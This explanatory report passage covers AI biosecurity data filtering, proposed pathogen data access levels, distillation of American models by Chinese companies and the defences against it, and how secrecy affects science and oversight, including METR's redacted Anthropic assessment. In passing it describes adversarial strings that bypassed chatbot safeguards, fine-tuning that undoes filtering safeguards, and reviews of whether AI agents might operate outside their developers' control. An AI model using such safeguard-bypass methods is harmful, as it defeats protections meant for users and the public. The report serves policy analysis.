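Later work suggests that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens, which preserved more of the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology than removing whole documents did. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about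 one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

The experiment closest to the biosecurity problem used protein models, which learn patterns in the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at others. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, scaling up a filtered model brought only 36 per cent of the usual improvement for viral proteins but 99 per cent for other proteins.

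Anyone who has the withheld sequences can reverse this cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the lost performance through fine-tuning. The cost rose with model size but stayed small even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, similarly concludes in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that filtering an open-weight model's training data slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data is public.

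Maiwald and colleagues also found that the models mostly needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family. This is encouraging for data controls because it means other data is a poor substitute. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, however, found that models could sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly by generalising between closely related species. A control that covered one notorious virus but not its relatives might therefore do little.

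None of these experiments measured anyone's ability to cause harm, but they suggest that filtering an open-weight model's training data protects against misuse only to the extent that attackers cannot get the removed data. Attackers who have it can fine-tune the model on it or paste it into a prompt.

### Five levels for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling access to new data by sorting it into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from the data.

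| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity |
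| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system and take away only results that have passed a check. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, they could not export its weights. Health researchers already use similar systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

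Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and institutional or regional committees would check the classification within a guaranteed time. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Researchers and their institutions would sign access agreements to use restricted data, and could appeal to a neutral body if they were refused. The rules would also bind private companies, unlike many American research rules, which apply only to institutions with government grants.

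The proposal exempts existing data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that removing public data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health work that relies on it. She argues that laboratories have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need. The proposal would restrict about 1 per cent of data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

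More than 100 researchers have called for controls on biological data. They signed a statement that was earlier and more general than the framework, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework.

The scheme should work best at BDL-3 and BDL-4. Much of the data at those levels comes from laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, and few groups can make them. At BDL-1, new sequences would add to the very large number already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the measurements matter more than the sequences, because it is hard to predict from genes alone how a virus will behave in a body. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models do this well, restricting the measurements would protect much less, and the levels would need revision.

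Outbreaks are the hardest case for access controls. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, since fast sharing saves lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a critique by a University of Virginia academic who otherwise admires the proposal, argues that this exception would be hardest to apply when it was most needed. Scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were choosing designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Automatically exempting any new human virus would avoid the delay, but it would also open the data on some of the viruses that most worry biosecurity experts.

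Scientists also have career reasons to resist. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) points out that promotion committees reward open code and open models, and that few would credit a managed release equally. The criticism concerns NTI's companion plan for biological AI tools, but it applies to datasets too. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. Their proposal therefore guarantees deadlines and appeals, but these would need money and staff.

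American policy is also pushing towards wider sharing. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology asks Congress to fund a single entry point to high-quality biological data and standards that make the data ready for AI. Wider sharing and access control can coexist if the shared system includes access levels from the start. Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit for openness, because developers would have less reason to withhold a model if the data needed to undo its safeguards were secure.

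The United States could make a useful start on its own because it generates most of the data in the higher levels, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. NIH could act before Congress by adding conditions to its grants. Bloomfield and colleagues think every country with major biological laboratories would eventually have to adopt similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all the others.

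### Rules that protect personal data

Governments already restrict some flows of data, mainly to protect the people the data describes. The broadest American example is the Department of Justice's rule *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect that April. It prohibits or restricts transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, including health and financial records, precise locations and biometric data such as fingerprints. The threshold is lowest for human genomes, where the rule applies to data on more than 100 people.

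Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* says the rule "functions like an export control". It bans sales by data brokers and any transaction that gives these countries access to bulk data on human genes and proteins, according to the *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*. Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers* reports that officials began enforcing it on 8 July 2025, after a 90-day grace period.

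The Department of Justice explained in a fact sheet that hostile governments could use such data to study Americans' habits, finances and health. The executive order behind the rule also mentioned, as a secondary concern, that large datasets could help these governments improve their AI. The rule does not cover ordinary public web text, so a Chinese company training language models loses almost nothing. It could hold back a company that wants to predict disease from Americans' genomes, though that company might find similar data elsewhere.

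NIH closed its controlled-access repositories to institutions in the same six countries on 4 April 2025. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gives the purpose as protecting participants' data. The ban covered 21 databases, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025). Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the databases hold data on subjects such as cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, and that NIH also ended projects already under way.

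NIH also restricts the use of its controlled-access data in generative AI, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing Security Measures for NIH Controlled-Access Data*. A model can memorise parts of its training data and later reproduce them, so a researcher who shared the model could expose patients' information.

The repositories show that data controls are feasible when users already have to apply for access, because the operator knows who they are and can shut them out. But the operator cannot easily confirm that a laboratory abroad has deleted its copies. Tighter security also affects researchers who remain eligible. In October 2025 a medical school in North Carolina paused its own researchers' access while it worked to meet a standard with 110 security controls, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). NIH nevertheless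 proposed a broader controlled-access policy that December and took comments until March 2026, according to its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). Many neuroscientists objected, partly because laboratories already remove identifying details before sharing data.

These rules may slow medical AI in the six countries, but they do little about engineered pandemics because they cover data about people, not the data about viruses that the proposed BDLs would cover. China's draft export ban on models trained on sensitive national data is also based on how sensitive the data is, not on what a model could learn to do with it.

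### Narrow dangers and general ability

Data controls can work against a narrow danger because the necessary data comes from few sources. For example, few laboratories can measure how mutations change a dangerous virus, and a small group that wanted to replace withheld measurements would need trained virologists, secure facilities and time. A state could make the measurements itself, so the controls would mainly add cost and delay. The barrier would also weaken as experiments became cheaper, and a single leak could end the protection for the leaked dataset.

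General ability comes from a huge variety of text, most of it replaceable. In the formula that Ho and colleagues used to measure algorithmic progress, the part of a model's prediction error that depends on the amount of data D is B/D^β. Estimates of β are typically around 0.3. If a developer lost 8.4 per cent of its text at random, that part of the error would grow by about 2.7 per cent, since (1 − 0.084)^−0.3 ≈ 1.027. The developer would barely notice the change, and could make up for it by collecting about 9 per cent more text.

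O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed the same share of documents, but all of them contained terms linked to one subject, and the model then scored no better than chance on the harder test of that subject. The comparison is rough because the formula treats all text as equally useful. Losing every example of computer code would hurt a model far more than losing a random sample of the same size. But much code is public, as are textbooks, encyclopedias and scientific papers. To limit the general ability of a rival's models, a government would have to keep the rival from nearly all of this material at once, including the copies it already has.

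## Can developers stop rivals from training on their models' outputs?

A company can also get training data through distillation, which means putting questions to another model and training its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

### How one model learns from another

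Suppose a strong model, the teacher, is asked how much a school will pay for 60 pens if they come in packs of 12 and each pack costs £3. The model calculates that the school needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs and will pay 5 × £3 = £15. A company that wants to improve a weaker model, the student, saves the question with this worked answer and collects thousands of similar pairs.

The company then trains the student on the pairs. Given the question, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely, then does the same for each token after it. If the student gives the teacher's successive tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, training reduces the sum −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ, which would be zero if every probability were 1. Because the pairs use the same method with different numbers, the student also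 gets better at new problems of the same kind.

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a richer version of distillation, in which the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns as well as its text. Commercial models don't output enough information for this, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Companies that distil a competitor's model therefore train on its text alone.

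A student model learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its final answers. A student trained only on the answer "£15" might learn to add 12 and 3, which gives the right result here but fails on the next problem. A final answer alone still has some use in reinforcement learning, because a program can check the student's own attempts against it.

Anthropic researchers trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. In a test of repairing real software, the first solved 80.4 per cent of the tasks and the second solved 71.8 per cent. The model trained on summaries was weaker but still capable at programming.

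A few good examples can be enough to train a student model that already has the necessary knowledge. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips and raised the model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 27 to 50 per cent. DeepSeek found that an open-weight model of the same size scored 47 per cent on that competition after reinforcement learning alone and 73 per cent after distillation from R1.

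Distillation is much worse at giving a student model broad new knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often thought the small models' answers were as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly copied its style and improved little on subjects that the training examples did not cover.

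Lambert adds that training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. The student also needs to train on its own attempts during large-scale reinforcement learning, and producing those attempts takes most of the compute. The teacher can supply tasks or grade the attempts, but it can't produce them for the student.

### The September 2026 advisory

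On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI).

The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also say the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

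Some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the mid-2025 end date would still be too early. The list for Moonshot includes a small gpt-oss model, which OpenAI released for anyone to run free.

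China rejected the accusations the next day. A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) object that the agencies provided no evidence, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance but did not dispute any of the allegations about particular companies, as Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

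The agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the disagreement is mostly about permission. This is awkward for American developers, because writers, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on work without consent or payment. Johnson (2026) mentions these suits alongside the American complaints in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

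In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic was reporting far larger numbers, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects. The table includes a daily average because the figures cover periods of different lengths.

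| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

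### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded in a joint report on 20 November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models through distillation. Anthropic makes a similar claim and uses it to defend chip export controls, arguing that Chinese companies' success does not show that the controls have failed if the companies got many of their abilities from American models. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it has long supported those controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

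Lambert, who helps build open models in the United States, is more sceptical. In February he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude too few to matter much for its next model. He took Moonshot and MiniMax's use of Claude more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model after its main training run. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, had 20 billion.

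Lambert still did not consider distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese companies achieve after the main training run. They would have to work out how to use the data, and their published research shows that they are very good at reinforcement learning. He thinks they use American models partly because they lack the chips to produce enough synthetic data themselves. A model trained by distillation can also surpass the model it learned from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to distillation inside the company.

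He made this assessment before Anthropic reported the much larger numbers. If exchanges are as long as he assumed, Alibaba's 151 million would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about nine times his estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That weakens his conclusion, but it doesn't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Nobody can tell from a count of exchanges how good a model would have been without them, and, as EconoTimes notes, the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

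Distillation probably saves followers time on particular skills, especially those they have not yet built their own methods to train. The defences that American companies recently added may provide better evidence of how much it matters. If distillation is as important as the agencies believe, Chinese models should fall further behind once those defences block access to American models' outputs, unless their developers find other models to distil.

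### How developers protect their models

Nearly all developers of closed models forbid customers from using the outputs to train competing models. These terms are difficult to enforce against a company in another country. The terms worried American academics and open-model developers in 2022 and 2023, but Lambert says no closed-model developer ever took action against the smaller ones.

Developers can also use more direct, technical measures, such as hiding a model's reasoning or showing only a summary, as OpenAI did with o1. Google at first let users see Gemini's reasoning and then hid it, probably for fear of distillation. This took away material that researchers had relied on for studies like *s1*, and customers could no longer use the reasoning to see where a wrong answer came from.

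Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts under false names. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which are among the customers least able to cope with delays or paperwork.

Developers can also refuse to serve whole countries. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. This policy shuts out honest Chinese researchers and businesses as well as the companies it accuses. China's own draft export controls, by contrast, exempt online access.

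Developers who monitor usage look for distillation in patterns of requests, because a single request usually looks ordinary. Signs include coordinated activity across accounts and a huge volume of near-identical questions about one valuable skill. But a researcher testing a model on thousands of similar problems can produce a similar pattern. Monitoring also requires software, and sometimes staff, to examine what customers write.

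The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. This could be the most harmful measure for customers suspected by mistake. They may never find out that their answers are worse, whereas a blocked customer can complain. A researcher could then publish inaccurate measurements of the model's abilities.

### Anthropic's changes in October 2026

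Anthropic announced on 12 October that, according to early evidence, distillers were harvesting about 90 to 99 per cent less data from Claude. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says its main motive for blocking distillation is safety, because companies can use it to approach the abilities of leading models without building similarly strong safeguards. As an example, it accuses Zhipu of distilling American models' hacking abilities. But the concern about missing safeguards applies to every open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards cheaply.

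The first change protects Claude's reasoning. Customers who build software on Claude receive its reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude now accepts this reasoning only if the earlier conversation is unchanged. The rule covers all accounts on the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August on several others. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it.

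Anthropic also now uses software that checks in two stages for attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of their first attempt.

Honest developers bear some of the burden. Many of their programs shorten a long conversation or change the available tools partway through, and these programs now produce errors until someone rewrites them. Developers can choose to continue without the earlier reasoning, but this can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude produces, which raises their bill. People who use Anthropic's own apps do not have to change anything.

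The detection software wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, but these can still make up a large share of everything it blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt at distillation and the software catches 90 per cent of these attempts. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 distillation attempts and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, 999 harmless requests. More than half of the blocks would then be mistakes. The share would be lower if the true false-alarm rate were well below 0.1 per cent or if distillation attempts were more common.

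Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing to sell trillions of tokens to distillers. A company that doesn't block distillers keeps them as customers, so it has a commercial incentive not to act. Anthropic therefore urged other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar protections, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

The reported fall is large, but Anthropic measured it on its own service, and the most precise figures cover reasoning, not final answers. What remains could also be useful. If a company had been collecting 1.5 trillion tokens every three months, a 90 per cent reduction would leave 150 billion, more than seven times the size of Olmo 3's dataset. A 99 per cent reduction would leave 15 billion, nearly the size of that dataset. But a student model would learn less from those tokens without the full reasoning.

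### Blacklists and bills in Washington

According to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (何, 2026), the White House science office called foreign distillation a national security threat earlier in 2026 and considered existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate. The main bill in response is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in April.

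As introduced, the bill would have the State Department publish a list of foreign companies and people who extract abilities from closed American models. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to companies on it. The president could also freeze the assets that those who extract abilities hold in the United States.

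The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects the law to cost $35 million up to 2031 and to affect very few additional people and companies (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

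The bill defines an attack broadly. Fraud counts, and so does breaking a developer's rule against training other models on its outputs. Private companies would therefore help decide what the government could punish, and they can change their terms at any time. The definition also covers foreigners outside China and Russia, so it could in principle apply to a Canadian student who broke Anthropic's terms by training a small model on Claude's answers.

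何 reports proposals to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protect open-source development and safety research. The bill already exempts training that the model's owner permits, but researchers would still need the owner's consent.

By mid-October, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Zhou also reports that David Sacks, a prominent AI adviser to Trump, suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for immediate government action.

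Zhipu's experience gives some reason to doubt that blacklisting would stop distillation. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for other reasons, yet the three agencies accuse it of extracting billions of tokens since then. A listing makes chips and other American products harder to buy, which raises the cost of training on the extracted data, but it does much less to stop someone from querying a model through a website.

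A milder bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to distinguish distillation attacks from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. Representative Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, told Johnson that foreign competitors can stay within six to twelve months of American companies while spending 5 to 10 per cent as much. He fears they will save their money and overtake the Americans later.

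Other proposals would make distilled models harder to sell. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and extend it to models distilled from the banned ones. Zhou described both as pending in mid-October. Neither proposal would stop a Chinese company from distilling an American model and selling the result in other markets.

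### Selling answers to everyone but competitors

The difficulty with all these defences is that the correct, detailed answers customers pay for are also the best material for training another model. Any customer can train on these answers, and a developer that makes them shorter or vaguer harms paying customers along with distillers.

A developer could offer its best model only inside its own apps, where it controls what users see. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling API access, since it is so basic to the business. The apps would also still have to show users the model's answers, which rivals could collect, so complete protection is possible only if the developer doesn't sell the model at all.

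Few companies could afford to keep a model to themselves. Suppose a company could sell access to a model for $1 billion a month and stay ahead of competitors for six months. If it kept the model to itself, it would stay ahead for eight months, but it would give up $6 billion for the extra two. It might do so if it could use the model to develop a much better one in the meantime, but it would still need money to pay for the chips.

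A government worried about dangerous abilities may value those two months more than the company does, especially if defenders can use them to repair vulnerable systems. One compromise is to sell first to a few known customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Competitors then get few outputs to train on during that period, but independent researchers also get little access to study the model.

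## What do these restrictions cost science and oversight?

Restrictions on knowledge also hinder people they don't target, including scientists in neighbouring fields and the officials and researchers who check AI companies' claims. Economists have measured some of these effects for earlier restrictions. The effects of secrecy in AI are harder to measure because nobody can count the experiments that outsiders would have done with results they never saw.

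### Secret patents in the Second World War

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied the effects of patent secrecy orders. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued about 11,200 of them, which barred inventors from disclosing their inventions or filing for patents abroad. The orders were concentrated in fields that mattered to the war, such as radar, electronics, cryptography and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended, so Gross could study what happened both while the orders were in force and afterwards.

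Companies that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected technical classes, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also limited commercial use of the inventions they covered and held back later inventions that built on them. But the orders appear to have achieved their purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

Patents are an imperfect measure because a company that stopped patenting its radar work may have continued it in private. Wartime secrecy also had a natural end, and most inventors presumably wanted to help win the war. Permanent secrecy orders for AI research would have neither advantage, so they could do more damage.

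### Investigations of scientists with links to China

In 2018 NIH began asking universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign funding or jobs, mostly in China. By early 2023 it had raised concerns about 246 people, 103 of whom had lost their jobs, according to Jeffrey Mervis's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023) in *Science*. The Justice Department's China Initiative ran during the same period.

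*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024), measured the effect on research using the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared Americans who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with colleagues in China became less productive relative to the others. The gap was wider in fields that had received more NIH money, and when the researchers took the papers' influence into account.

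*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Britta Glennon and three colleagues, covers science and engineering more broadly. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the country afterwards. Rising hostility toward ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States appeared to reduce their productivity by 2 to 6 per cent. Scientists in China cited American work much less than before, but their average productivity did not noticeably change.

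Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found more harm on the Chinese side in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* After the China Initiative began, the average quality of papers fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans, especially the most productive. The two results are compatible because a campaign can hurt researchers who depend on American partners without changing the national average.

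The loss of 103 people is too small to explain a 2 to 6 per cent decline among so many scientists. Much of the decline probably came from people whom nobody had investigated. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, and that 45 per cent of those who had received federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. The sample was not random, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

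None of these studies looks at AI separately, but the field is unusually exposed to these restrictions. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States.

### What AI research gains from openness

Other researchers can find mistakes in published work. In 2022, Google DeepMind researchers corrected OpenAI's 2020 conclusions about how to balance model size and training data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) checked that correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*, though they had to reconstruct the data from a published graph. They found that one of DeepMind's three methods had produced error margins so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. DeepMind's main conclusion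 still held. If OpenAI's 2020 paper had stayed private, OpenAI might have wasted compute for longer, and every competitor would have had to work out the right balance alone.

Replication also requires the model to remain available. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, counted about 100 academic papers that had used it. OpenAI later restored access for researchers at its own discretion.

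Newcomers learn from published models and training records. In 2023 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia, a set of 16 language models, with 154 saved stages of each training run and the exact order of the training data. A student can use this material to study when a model learns a particular fact, which is impossible with only a finished commercial model. Leading companies can teach newcomers, but they choose whom to teach and what those people may later publish.

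Safety researchers outside the AI companies also depend on open models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that bypassed chatbots' safeguards. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the companies learned of a weakness that remained after their own testing. Attackers could use the published method too, so the benefit depended on how well the companies responded.

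The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rough measure of how much AI companies still disclose. The average score fell in 2025, almost to its 2023 level of 37 out of 100. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney to 95 for IBM. IBM's score shows that a company can sell AI and still disclose a great deal, but IBM does not compete at the frontier, so it has less to lose by disclosing.

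Openness also makes AI advance faster, because researchers waste less time on errors and dead ends. For people who think AI is advancing too quickly, losing replication and shared results is therefore partly a benefit of secrecy, though they also lose outside checks on safety.

### The evidence behind METR's assessment

Secrecy meant to keep information from rivals can also keep it from overseers, as in METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed researchers and saw internal measurements of training and scores for unreleased models. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

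METR's team estimated that progress had become twice as fast, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mainly a combined score from many tests, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, that figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader with only this evidence could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or had nearly tripled. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish, and acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue.

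Anthropic had already told the public less than it reported privately. According to Brinsa, its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

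Earlier reviews lost less to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. The companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions METR noted in the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report.

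The November assessment was instead about how fast AI research was progressing and why. The best evidence on this is a record of what makes research faster, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. More generous redaction rules would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

The British Parliament then met the same obstacle. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic could keep the information from the public and still give Parliament a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning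 reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

### Ways to let overseers in

Anthropic's main remedy is to give selected outsiders access that it won't give the public. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR can disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still can't check the redacted material.

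California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly lets large developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish. Developers have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can find the evidence later.

Legislators could also demand the redacted material. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get METR's report at all, but he urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

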